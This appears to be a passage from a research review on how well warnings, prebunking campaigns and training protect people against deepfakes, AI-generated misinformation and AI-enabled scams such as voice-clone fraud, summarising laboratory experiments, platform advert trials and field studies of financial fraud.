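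Zhang's newspaper article *'Inoculation' helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* presents this as an improvement in people's ability to recognise fakes. The study's design can't support that claim, because every participant saw a deepfake, so a general rise in suspicion would have produced the same result. Lower credibility also did not remove the videos' influence. Zhang and colleagues report that deepfakes arguing against a participant's own position led to greater agreement with the false message.

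### Teaching the persuasion instead of the pixels

Tips about hands and shadows don't help against a false story in plain text. Guo and colleagues, whose briefing was discussed earlier, tried to teach people about persuasion tactics, which change more slowly than image generators. They used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, appeals to fear and fabricated information appeared together more often than chance would predict.

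The briefing described 13 groups of strategies, how common each was and which tended to occur together. Participants practised on three claims and received feedback. The full version added a reminder that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false.

In the main experiment, 749 American adults received either the full briefing, the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Each then rated 20 claims about recent events from 1 to 7 for believability. Seven of the claims were true and 13 were falsehoods written by AI. The main measure was discernment, the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

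The full briefing widened that gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, the non-significant average gain mentioned earlier. The gap grew by 0.42 points on topics unfamiliar to participants (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues had planned the test of this difference in advance, and it was significant (p = .0004).

Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7, so the gain came from lower belief in false claims. That is a better result than general warnings produce. The accuracy prompt, a common alternative, did not significantly help on familiar or unfamiliar topics.

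The gain on unfamiliar claims is promising because new attacks usually involve claims that people can't check against what they already know. But the effect is small and appears in a subset of the data, and the lower end of its interval is close to zero. Participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. The strategy briefings had a completion rate of 85%, against 92% for the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated. All the false claims came from AI, and nobody has measured how long the gain lasts.

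Guo and colleagues also tested the briefing on language models, which platforms could use to screen posts. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered as simulated American adults, and the full briefing widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 points to 2.06. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without the reminder, its gap fell from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims lower but not false ones. Adding the reminder reversed this drop. The version without the reminder did no detectable harm to the human participants, so how much the reminder matters for people is still uncertain.

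A list of effective persuasion strategies can also help people write more convincing lies. To measure this, Guo and colleagues had an AI model write 2,000 false claims about 20 events, with varying amounts of guidance from the playbook. AI judges, again playing simulated Americans, rated how believable the claims were. The average rating rose from 2.68 out of 7 without guidance to 2.94 with it. When the judges received the full briefing, their ratings of the most believable set fell to 0.32 points below the average without guidance. Even with guidance, the AI's claims were less convincing than false or misleading claims that had actually circulated about the same events, which scored 3.13.

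The defence therefore outweighed the attacker's gain, but only when every judge had read the briefing. In public, an attacker can use the playbook on people who have never seen the briefing. The test also contained no true claims, so it measured how much the briefing reduced belief, not whether it improved judgement. No humans took part, because Guo and colleagues thought it wrong to show people so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods. They release the generated claims and prompts only on request.

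### When viewers know the video is fake

All of these studies assume that a fake stops influencing people once they recognise it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested that assumption in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a video, apparently shot secretly in a bar, in which a fictional council official admitted taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

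In the second experiment, others read only a general notice that deepfakes exist. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed a genuine version of the confession, with an actor, and a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. The table shows the share of people in that experiment who thought the official was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General notice | Flagged as a deepfake |
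|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession drowned out | 10.4% | – | – |

Flagging the deepfake removed about half of its influence. Some of the remaining influence could have come from people who didn't believe the flag, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still relied on the video's content to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third, 15 of 30 did the same when judging the influencer.

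One explanation is that participants knew they were judging an invented person, so some may have treated the flag as part of the plot or guessed that the character was guilty anyway. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups in their second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

A larger study by an overlapping team adds support for the main finding. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still believed in it more strongly than people who had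 seen no video.

The researchers then tried to strengthen the warning by discrediting the witness. One introduction presented her as a respected doctor and another as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered belief in the accusation, but it did not make the warning more effective. Together, the warning and the discrediting introduction removed only about half of the video's effect.

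Spearing and colleagues suggest that a retraction leaves a gap in people's account of what happened. People know that someone drove the car, but the only name they have comes from the flagged video. If this is right, a warning should work better when it comes with the true explanation, though the team hasn't tested this. The gap may also explain why fakes of well-known people are easier to dismiss. Viewers of the Zelensky video already knew a good deal about the president's position, while nobody knew anything about the fictional politician.

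Deepfakes may do politicians some damage even when viewers doubt the videos. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a two-country study in which participants rated altered videos as far less believable than genuine ones, yet the deepfakes still harmed the politicians' reputations.

### The liar's dividend

Added doubt also helps people with something to hide, who can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Public warnings could make this easier, because a politician caught on camera can truthfully say that experts have warned about deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues recount how, in January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that his concession video was a deepfake. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of trying to get cheerleaders off their squad with a faked video of them vaping. Forensic experts found no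 sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer said that he had relied on his "naked eye".

The best evidence on politicians comes from a series of survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans, summarised in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a brief from the governance research network EGAP. Participants learned about a real scandal and then read one of several responses from the politician involved. Politicians who falsely dismissed the scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised, even among voters of the other party.

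Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes an experiment in which 44% of people who had read about a scandal said they would not support the politician. Opposition fell to between 32% and 34% among those who then saw the politician call the story misinformation. When people saw the scandal on video, the researchers in most cases found no such benefit to the politician.

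This suggests that people still treat footage as strong evidence, at least when the only person disputing it has an obvious motive. A false flag from a more credible source can do more damage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants saw the genuine confession with a false flag that appeared to come from the social media platform. The share who relied on the video to judge the official guilty was 65.8%, compared with 89.7% without the flag. In the third experiment, a false flag made little difference (78.9% against 83.3%).

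None of these studies tested the sequence that matters most for public warnings, in which people hear an official warning and later hear a politician dismiss a real video as fake. Ternovski and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because their notice made people doubt a real video that nobody had disputed. Video may also become easier to dismiss as people see more convincing fakes.

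### What separates better judgement from more doubt

A simple model from Lewis and colleagues helps to explain the pattern. If a share π of videos are fake, and H and FA are the hit and false-alarm rates introduced earlier, the chance that a suspected video really is fake is

πH / [πH + (1 − π)FA]

A bare alarm doesn't help viewers tell a fake from a genuine video. It can only raise their estimate of π, so they need less evidence before they call something fake, and H and FA rise together. A useful warning raises H by more than the added suspicion alone would, or lowers FA. Tips about visible errors do this to some extent, and so do facts about the subject, as the election experiments by Carey and colleagues showed.

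A warning's usefulness also depends on how common fakes are. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, 10 of the 15 images were fake, and about 88% of viewers' suspicions were correct, with or without the illustrated tips. If only 10 of 1,000 images in a person's feed were fake, and people caught fakes and doubted real images at the same rates as in the experiment, those who had seen the illustrated tips would catch 1.3 more fakes than untrained people and wrongly doubt 39 more real images. Those who had seen the written tips would catch 0.7 more fakes and wrongly doubt 10 more real images. In both groups, only about 4% of suspicions would be correct. The differences between the two sets of tips are well within the margin of error, but a laboratory test with so many fakes can make training look more useful than it would be in everyday life.

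A warning about one expected fake, like Ukraine's, avoids much of this problem because it gives people no reason to doubt other videos. It also doesn't become obsolete as generators improve. Its main risk is that the prediction is wrong. If officials predict a fake confession and a genuine one appears, people may reject it, as some participants did when a genuine video was wrongly flagged as fake.

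Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes. That goes further than their evidence. In their second experiment, a general warning cut the share of people who relied on the deepfake by 24 points and the share who relied on the genuine video by only 8. With about 40 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the larger studies show little sign that general warnings make people more accurate. If officials have to warn about fakes of a leader, saying where genuine announcements will appear gives viewers a reason to accept the real video as well as to reject the forged one.

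## Does prebunking work on social media platforms?

Laboratory experiments pay people to watch a prebunking message and usually test them straight afterwards. On a social media platform, the same message is an advert that people can skip, and weeks may pass before they see anything it could help them resist. Several teams have run trials under these conditions, but nearly all of them measured whether viewers could identify a manipulation technique when asked, which doesn't show whether the message reduced harm.

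### The YouTube trial and its cost

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two inoculation videos that had worked in their laboratory experiments as YouTube adverts, shown to American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. One video dealt with emotionally manipulative language and the other with false dichotomies, which present two options as if no others existed. Over 15 days the adverts were shown to about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds.

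Within 24 hours, YouTube put one optional question to a random 30% of those viewers. It showed an invented headline, such as a claim that "we" must either improve education or deal with street crime, and asked which technique the headline used, with four possible answers. The team compared the answers of 11,432 viewers with those of 11,200 similar users who had seen neither video. Viewers were about five percentage points more likely to answer correctly. The standardised effect (Cohen's h) was 0.09, just under the 0.10 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

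Even this small gain may be partly due to selection, because viewers could skip the advert and those who stayed for 30 seconds may pay more attention than the control group, which was not filtered in this way. Every test headline contained a manipulation technique, so the trial could not show whether viewers had started to see manipulation in honest headlines.

The published price allows a rough estimate of cost. Each 30-second view cost about $0.05, so the whole campaign cost about $48,000. If the five-point gain applied to everyone who watched, then

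cost per additional correct answer = $0.05 ÷ 0.05 = $1

and about 48,000 more people could name the technique. That is cheap, but the dollar buys one more correct answer to a multiple-choice question within a day. If one in 1,000 of those people later avoided a loss because of the video, each avoided loss would cost $1,000. Nobody has measured that last proportion.

### The Instagram trial

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. In February 2025 they showed 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. The video warned about fearmongering, using a fake headline linking yoga to cancer as its example. Between one and ten days later, a poll in the users' feeds showed an invented headline and asked them to choose between two answers. The team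 repeated the poll after five months.

| | Saw the video | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answered the first poll | 0.85% | 0.34% |
| Number of answers, first poll | 403 | 403 |
| Correct, first poll | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Number of answers, five months later | 244 | 432 |
| Correct, five months later | 66.4% | 44.0% |

The gap was 21 points at first (95% interval 14.6 to 28.0) and 22 points after five months. But the two groups differed in more than whether they saw the video. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the team put users born in April, July or October in the control group, a sensible substitute for random assignment. In the treatment group, however, they polled only people who had watched at least half of the video (about 45,000 users, or 12% of those reached). The control group had no equivalent filter, so it included people who would have scrolled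 past the video.

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that keen users were more likely to watch and to answer, and they say designs like theirs often show a best case. They also don't know whether the same people answered both polls. They present the stability over five months as a strength, but a lasting difference between the two groups of people would also produce it. The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so something about that single headline probably led many people to the wrong answer.

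The trial recorded one real action, clicks on the poll's link to more information. Users who had watched the video clicked the link 0.31% of the time it appeared, compared with 0.11% for the control group. The same filter could explain that difference. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study and the campaign.

### How quickly the effect fades

Experiments that follow people over time show much more forgetting. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A text about scientists' agreement on climate change had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The Bad News game had an effect of 0.78 immediately and 0.24 by day nine, when it was no longer significant.

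A short video on emotional language, the format closest to an advert, had a smaller initial effect of 0.30. In the last experiment, some viewers also saw a second video nine days after the first. The table shows how much better each group could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones than people who had seen no inoculation video.

| Second video, nine days later | Effect after 29 days (95% interval) |
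|---|---|
| None | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) |
| Reminder that misinformation is a threat | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| The original video again | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) |
| Reminder of how to spot the technique | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58) |

Reminding people of the threat, the closest thing here to a bare public warning, added almost nothing. The only booster that clearly helped was a reminder of what to look for. Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted how well they later resisted misinformation, while how motivated they felt mattered much less. A government or company that repeats "beware of fakes" every few weeks would therefore probably do better to repeat what to look for.

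The same paper is less clear about how long a video's effect lasts without a booster. According to its discussion, the effects of the games and videos stopped being significant within two weeks, but in the experiment above the effect was still significant after 29 days. Early testing may explain the conflict, because Maertens and colleagues count a quiz right after the video as a kind of booster.

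Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, measured how much it matters whether people take a quiz right after a prebunking video. Two days after watching, people who had judged some posts immediately after the video outperformed the control group by 0.42 standard deviations. Those who had watched it without the quiz outperformed the control group by 0.01, a negligible difference. A second experiment with a game gave very similar results.

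Most people who see an advert never take a test afterwards, so if Capewell and colleagues are right, laboratory studies that question people immediately will exaggerate how long the effects of a public campaign last. It also becomes harder to attribute the five-month result on Instagram to a 19-second video. Rapid fading is manageable before an election, because the date is public and adverts can run in the final weeks. It is a bigger problem for warnings about fraud or fake crisis videos, which have no fixed date.

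### Jigsaw's campaigns in Europe

Jigsaw has taken prebunking to far larger audiences. In autumn 2022 it ran six video adverts in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to counter claims that Ukrainian refugees were violent and to blame for the rising cost of living. According to Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, the adverts reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in two weeks. The report also cites a survey that found viewers were better at recognising disinformation tactics, but it gives no figure.

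The largest campaign ran around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, was one of the partners and describes the campaign in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*. The adverts ran in Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and Poland and explained scapegoating, personal discrediting and "decontextualization", which means using material out of context, including AI-generated content. YouTube asked 304,565 people one question within 48 hours. Viewers' ability to identify the tactic was 1.53 percentage points higher than the control groups'. Some videos had no effect in Germany or Poland.

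Moonshot says the campaign reached over 120 million people and helped more than 1.5 million of them. It got the second figure by multiplying each video's audience by the gain in the survey, so that figure counts people who could probably answer one more question correctly, not people who resisted a falsehood. The first figure may be too high. The audiences listed for the separate videos add up to about 120 million, so people who saw two videos may have been counted twice.

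A later, more demanding evaluation, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over about three months after the vote. Participants watched either one of the campaign videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, chosen at random, and then judged both manipulative and harmless posts. The campaign videos improved people's ability to tell the two apart and slightly improved their stated sharing choices, with effects between about 0.08 and 0.38 standard deviations.

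This is the best evidence for the campaign's content, though several of its authors worked at Jigsaw or Moonshot. But it measured what people said they would share, minutes after a video they had to watch. Moonshot divides its laboratory gains by six when it estimates the effect of adverts. Moonshot also reports that the videos on scapegoating and discrediting helped well-educated people much more than others. The discrediting video improved judgement by 2.8% among people with more education and 0.15% among those with less. If less educated viewers are also easier to deceive, the adverts helped the most vulnerable people least.

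Few people seem to have remembered the campaign. Biddlestone and colleagues asked about 12,600 people, and 406 remembered seeing the video or another from the same campaign in the previous three months. This understates how many saw it at the time, because the campaign had ended about three months earlier and some of those asked lived in countries where the adverts never ran.

Results elsewhere vary. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* reports an average gain of 8.7% from a campaign in July 2024, compared with 5.4% in Germany and 1.8% in Indonesia the year before. The Ukrainian videos used local influencers and humour. The largest gain, 17.8%, came from a video on "astroturfing", or faking a grassroots movement. Moonshot suggests the video gave people a useful name for something they already saw around them. That would help, but when a test involves picking the right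 name for a technique, people can also score higher just by learning a new word.

### From recognition to sharing

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the emotional-language video used by Roozenbeek and colleagues helps people notice manipulation unprompted, rather than name the technique when asked. In four randomised experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and watched either that video or an unrelated one partway through. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts about emotional manipulation. The effect disappeared when the feed contained real tweets, or invented posts that used other techniques as well.

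Strong emotion in a tweet is not always manipulation, so viewers may have had no reason to avoid the real tweets that used it. That doesn't explain the result from the mixed feed of invented posts, where the researchers knew which posts were manipulative and the video still made no difference to sharing them.

Only one of these prebunking trials tracked what people posted. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter (now X) accounts that followed people whose tweets had been flagged for misinformation. Half were meant to see a 30-second inoculation video and half a video about children's learning. They found no meaningful change in the emotional tone of posts or in links to unreliable sites. In the pilot, such links made up about 0.47% of tweets with links in both groups.

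The trial was unlikely to detect a change. For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the adverts at only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' lists, and about a quarter of those saw a video, so roughly 7.5% of the sample saw one. If the video cut links to unreliable sites by a tenth among the people who saw it, the total for the whole sample would fall by 0.75%, or about 290 links out of 39,000. Ordinary variation between accounts could easily hide that. When the researchers tried different time windows, they got statistically significant results in opposite directions. They conclude that the trial neither shows an effect nor rules one out.

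They also explain why any effect on sharing is likely to be small. The video can only change what someone shares if that person shares falsehoods by mistake rather than out of habit or political loyalty, watches the video properly, and then meets a falsehood they would have shared before the lesson fades. Each condition removes more people, as in the earlier voice-clone example. In a different study that Roozenbeek and colleagues discuss, a quiz on spotting online trolls did produce a clear change, but its players retweeted less of everything for a week, which may only mean that they had become more cautious.

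Researchers can measure sharing when a trial is large enough and the platform records who saw what. Lin, Garro and Pennycook tested adverts containing accuracy prompts, not prebunking, in a randomised trial with 33 million Facebook users. The adverts made people who had recently shared misinformation 2.6% less likely to share more of it in the following hour.

Without such measurements, forecasts of what prebunking could achieve depend on assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates prebunking on Twitter using the strongest result from the YouTube trial. Its simulation assumes that the effect carries over to Twitter, lasts a month and reduces sharing in proportion to the gain in recognition. The findings on fading and on simulated feeds make all three assumptions doubtful.

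Jigsaw's partners did not compare how viewers and non-viewers voted, and none of the trials recorded whether viewers lost less money to fraud. The videos closest to AI-enabled attacks covered decontextualised AI content in the EU and astroturfing in Ukraine, where Moonshot says Russian operations use generative AI to fake local opinion. Both campaigns tested people with a question about a headline. No team has yet run adverts that predicted a specific AI-generated fake and then measured how people responded when it appeared.

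## Do warnings protect people from AI-enabled scams?

Fraud leaves financial records, so researchers can measure the outcome that the social media trials missed, and two field studies have done so. A Danish bank's warning to its customers had no detectable effect on fraud, while a telephone game in Uganda that let people practise handling scams cut the money they lost by 20%. Both studies dealt with fraud in general. None of the trials described here tested a warning about a cloned voice or a fake video call, so we have to judge how well results from ordinary fraud apply to AI-enabled scams.

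### What AI changes

In February 2026, criminals tricked Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, out of about €95 million. They used a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and an AI copy of a well-known business lawyer's voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, believed the request and told the finance department to arrange transfers to foreign accounts. In September, €36 million was still missing.

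Criminals have long impersonated bosses to order payments. This used to be harder to do well because the caller's voice was unfamiliar and the grammar in messages often didn't match the boss's. AI tools remove both signs, can add a fake video of the boss's face, and let a criminal cheaply write a different message for each target.

This makes teaching people to look for flaws less useful. In a December notice about criminals who impersonate officials, the FBI (2025) advised people to listen closely to tone and word choice to tell a genuine call from a cloned one, but conceded in the same sentence that the two "can sound nearly identical". It also told people to contact security officials or the FBI when in doubt, which works however good the clone is.

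### The FBI's notices of 2026

On 15 October 2026, 19 days before the American midterm elections, the FBI published *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026). The warning describes four schemes: "investment pools" that promise donors a payout if a candidate wins, fake political fundraising committees, merchandise that never arrives, and texts that link to a fake voter registration page. It updates the FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024) and adds a passage on AI tools that generate realistic voices, images and messages in the name of candidates, campaigns and government bodies.

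Press coverage emphasized cloned voices, as in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026), although none of the four schemes needs one. The most useful advice in the notice also has nothing to do with AI. Donors can look up a committee on the Federal Election Commission's website, voters can check their registration at vote.gov, and a campaign donation never earns a return. This kind of factual information about how the system works helped in the election experiments by Carey and colleagues. But the whole country received the notice at once, so there is no unwarned group to compare against to measure how much fraud it prevented.

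By issuing warnings, police also give criminals someone to imitate. *The FBI warns that scammers are impersonating its agents to rob victims* (Komando, 2026) describes an FBI alert of 20 July about fraudsters who approach people who have already lost money. The fraudsters use AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials and copies of ic3.gov, the site where Americans report online crime.

### Altman's warning to the banks

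On 22 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned a Federal Reserve conference in Washington of a "significant impending fraud crisis" (Fortune, 2025). He was most worried about banks that accept a voiceprint, a digital model of a customer's voice, as proof of identity. Such systems can be simple. Customers of the Irish bank AIB enrol by repeating the phrase "My Voice is my Password", according to its *What is Voice ID?*. Altman said a tool for beating these checks was coming "very, very soon", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*.

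In one respect this was a well-aimed warning. It named a particular weakness to an audience that could remove it.

There is little sign that Altman's speech itself changed what banks did. Amazon shut down its voice-identification service for call centres in May 2026, but it had stopped accepting new customers two months before the speech, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). At least one lender moved the other way. In *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*, Piedmont Advantage Credit Union promised members a voiceprint service from the beginning of 2026, citing better security as one reason.

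By September 2026, the banking industry was reconsidering such checks, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026). Banks had reasons to do so besides Altman's warning, since Fox Business notes that the concern was not new when he raised it, and voice cloning kept improving in the meantime. The Fideuram theft, seven months after his speech, confirms his general forecast of fraud by cloned voice but not his narrower one about voiceprints, because the clone deceived an executive and no voiceprint system was involved.

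### Two tests against real losses

In late September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online banking site, mainly to customers over 40. The bank warned them about criminals who phone people while pretending to be the bank, the tax authority or the police. It told them to hang up and call the bank if such a caller asked for their login code.

In *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024) compared customers over 40 with younger customers before and after a bank's awareness message. They used data on the 247 fraud victims the bank recorded over about a year and a sample of 1,200 other customers. They found no significant effect in any of their statistical models, and fraud rose more among the over-40s than among younger customers after the message.

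Of the 247 cases, 149 were telephone scams aimed at customers' login details, as the message had predicted. The message also told people exactly what to do. The most likely reason it failed is that customers didn't read it or had forgotten it by the time a criminal called. With so few cases, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. One of the bank's anti-fraud experts suggested another problem, which is that it is odd for a bank to tell people to distrust callers who say they are from the bank. Customers who trust the bank enough to follow its advice may also trust someone who impersonates it.

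The most encouraging evidence in this area is a randomised trial in Uganda with 27,162 people who keep and send money through their phones (Bird and Mazer, 2026, *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*). The treatment was an interactive audio story about a couple with a small business. Callers ask the couple for a PIN, pose as the payment company or offer a prize. The player has to choose a response under time pressure and then hears what happens. The game teaches players to stop, check through a trusted channel, and then refuse or report.

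Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. They were also 2.9 percentage points more likely to save through mobile money and 5.3 points more likely to say that the service felt safer. If the game had only made people suspicious, some of them would probably have stopped using the service.

Bird and Mazer also sent fraud-prevention text messages to trained and untrained users. Among trained users, the share who filed a fraud complaint with the regulator rose by 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%. The same texts did not lead untrained users to protect themselves, and their scores on knowledge, attitudes and practices barely changed (0.026 standard deviations, not significant). This is close to a direct test of a bare alert against practice.

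The 20% saving calls for some caution because it came from recent fraud victims, a much smaller group than the full sample. Bird and Mazer estimate that the game could prevent 160,000 to 205,000 frauds a year in Uganda, worth $3.5 million to $4.5 million, for about $30,000 if phone companies waived their charges. Their estimate assumes that 72.7% of 11.4 million users would finish the game, which seems optimistic for something people would find in a phone menu.

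The trial also shows why national fraud totals are a poor guide to whether warnings work. Complaints rose while losses fell, so the regulator's complaint figures alone would have suggested that fraud was getting worse. Jensen and colleagues describe a campaign in Australia and New Zealand that likewise increased reporting. If a campaign cut true losses by a tenth but raised the share that victims report from 10% to 15%, recorded losses would rise by 35%. The $12.5 billion in consumer fraud losses that Americans reported for 2024 also depends on both how many victims came forward and how many attempts criminals made.

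### Mock scams and fading protection

Researchers can also test warnings by trying a harmless mock scam on the people they warned. Jensen and colleagues summarise a 2014 experiment by Scheibe and others in which volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims. The volunteers warned some victims about the scam that a mock call would later use, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest only about television. The mock call came two or four weeks later, and both warnings made victims less likely to fall for it. Those warned about the same scam more often refused outright, but their advantage shrank with time, whereas the warning about a different scam stayed effective.

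Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, measured the fading over a longer period and included genuine offers to separate judgement from general caution. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or nothing. The lesson covered five common investment fraud techniques, such as promises of exorbitant returns and false urgency. Participants then rated how likely they were to invest in fraudulent and genuine offers, from 1 to 10. After three months, half of those who had received a lesson got it again in the other format as a reminder.

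| | Willingness to invest in fraudulent offers | Willingness to invest in genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards: no lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Straight afterwards: text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Straight afterwards: video | 3.21 | 4.80 |
| Six months later: no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months later: text only | 5.6 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months later: video only | 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months later: lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

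The lessons cut interest in the frauds by about 40% at first and made people only slightly warier of the genuine offer, a better improvement in judgement than most deepfake warnings achieved. Six months later, the effect had disappeared among people who had seen a single lesson. Among those who also received a reminder, interest in the frauds was 9.5% lower than in the control group, roughly a quarter of the original effect, and interest in genuine offers did not differ significantly. Every group still preferred the fraudulent offers to the genuine ones.

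The benefit went mainly to people who scored higher on tests of reasoning and financial knowledge. Six months later, among the third with the lowest reasoning scores, people who had read only the text worried less about losing money in the frauds than people who had received no lesson. There was no such split among people who watched the video. Official notices are usually written, so they may be least helpful to the people who are easiest to deceive.

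The investments were imaginary, and people risked nothing by saying what they would do. Real temptation may be stronger. The pitches were also written, whereas a live caller can answer objections.

### Phishing training at work

Employers have run the largest trials that measure how people behave. Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a malicious link or giving up a password, and many companies send their own staff fake ones, then show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed such a programme among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group, over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked were randomly assigned to see one of four kinds of lesson or just an error page.

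Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The difference was statistically significant, and with nearly 4,000 people in each group, the trial could easily have detected a much larger benefit. Annual security courses did no better, since employees who had taken one within the past month clicked as often as those who had last taken one over a year earlier.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. An Outlook password request caught 1.8% of recipients, while a notice about vacation policy caught 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues did not compare AI-written emails with others, but their figures suggest that if AI lets a criminal replace a weak lure with a strong one, the rise in clicks would far exceed any reduction from this kind of training. An intruder who needs only one password also benefits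 almost as much from 90 clicks as from 100.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because people who finished a static page showed no such improvement. This fits the Ugandan result, where practice worked but text didn't.

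In another workplace study, by Lain and others, which Ho and colleagues review, emails that only warned staff of the consequences of failing future tests worked as well as training. This seems to conflict with the finding that text messages did not help in Uganda. One possible reason is that office workers already know what to do with a suspicious email and need a nudge, while many of the Ugandan users had not yet learned a routine.

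### Warnings at the moment of payment

If warnings lose their effect over time, banks could show them just before a customer sends money. National Australia Bank displays an alert when a payment looks out of character or resembles a scam. The Paypers reported that customers abandoned about $22.5 million in payments in one November. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, quotes the bank's Chris Sheehan as saying that customers abandoned more than $195 million in payments over the six months to March 2025.

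These sums are large, but they don't measure prevented fraud. Some of the payments were surely genuine purchases that people abandoned because of the alert, and some victims may have sent the money later by another route. To measure prevented fraud, a bank would have to withhold the alert from a random share of suspicious payments and compare confirmed losses, which raises an ethical problem. Researchers have registered two trials that come close to this. *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (2023) is a plan for a randomised test on a major Chinese payment platform. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, which involves researchers from the Central Bank of Ireland, is a plan to compare tips and warnings in a simulated banking app. The registry lists both as in development.

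People may not read a warning even when it is well timed. The Paypers reported a British survey for a payment-security company in which 33% of adults said they read fraud warnings before paying. In PYMNTS's *Block and PayPal Say Scams Are Now an Industry*, executives at the two payment companies said that too many warnings produce a "click-through culture". A bank that warns about every transfer trains its customers to dismiss the warning, so it needs to reserve alerts for payments that its own systems flag as suspicious.

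Authorities can also write to people who already appear to be victims. The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* summarises an Australian project in which such letters led to 75% fewer risky transfers. But the summary gives no comparison group, and some victims will stop sending money without a letter because they run out or grow suspicious.

### Code words and call-backs

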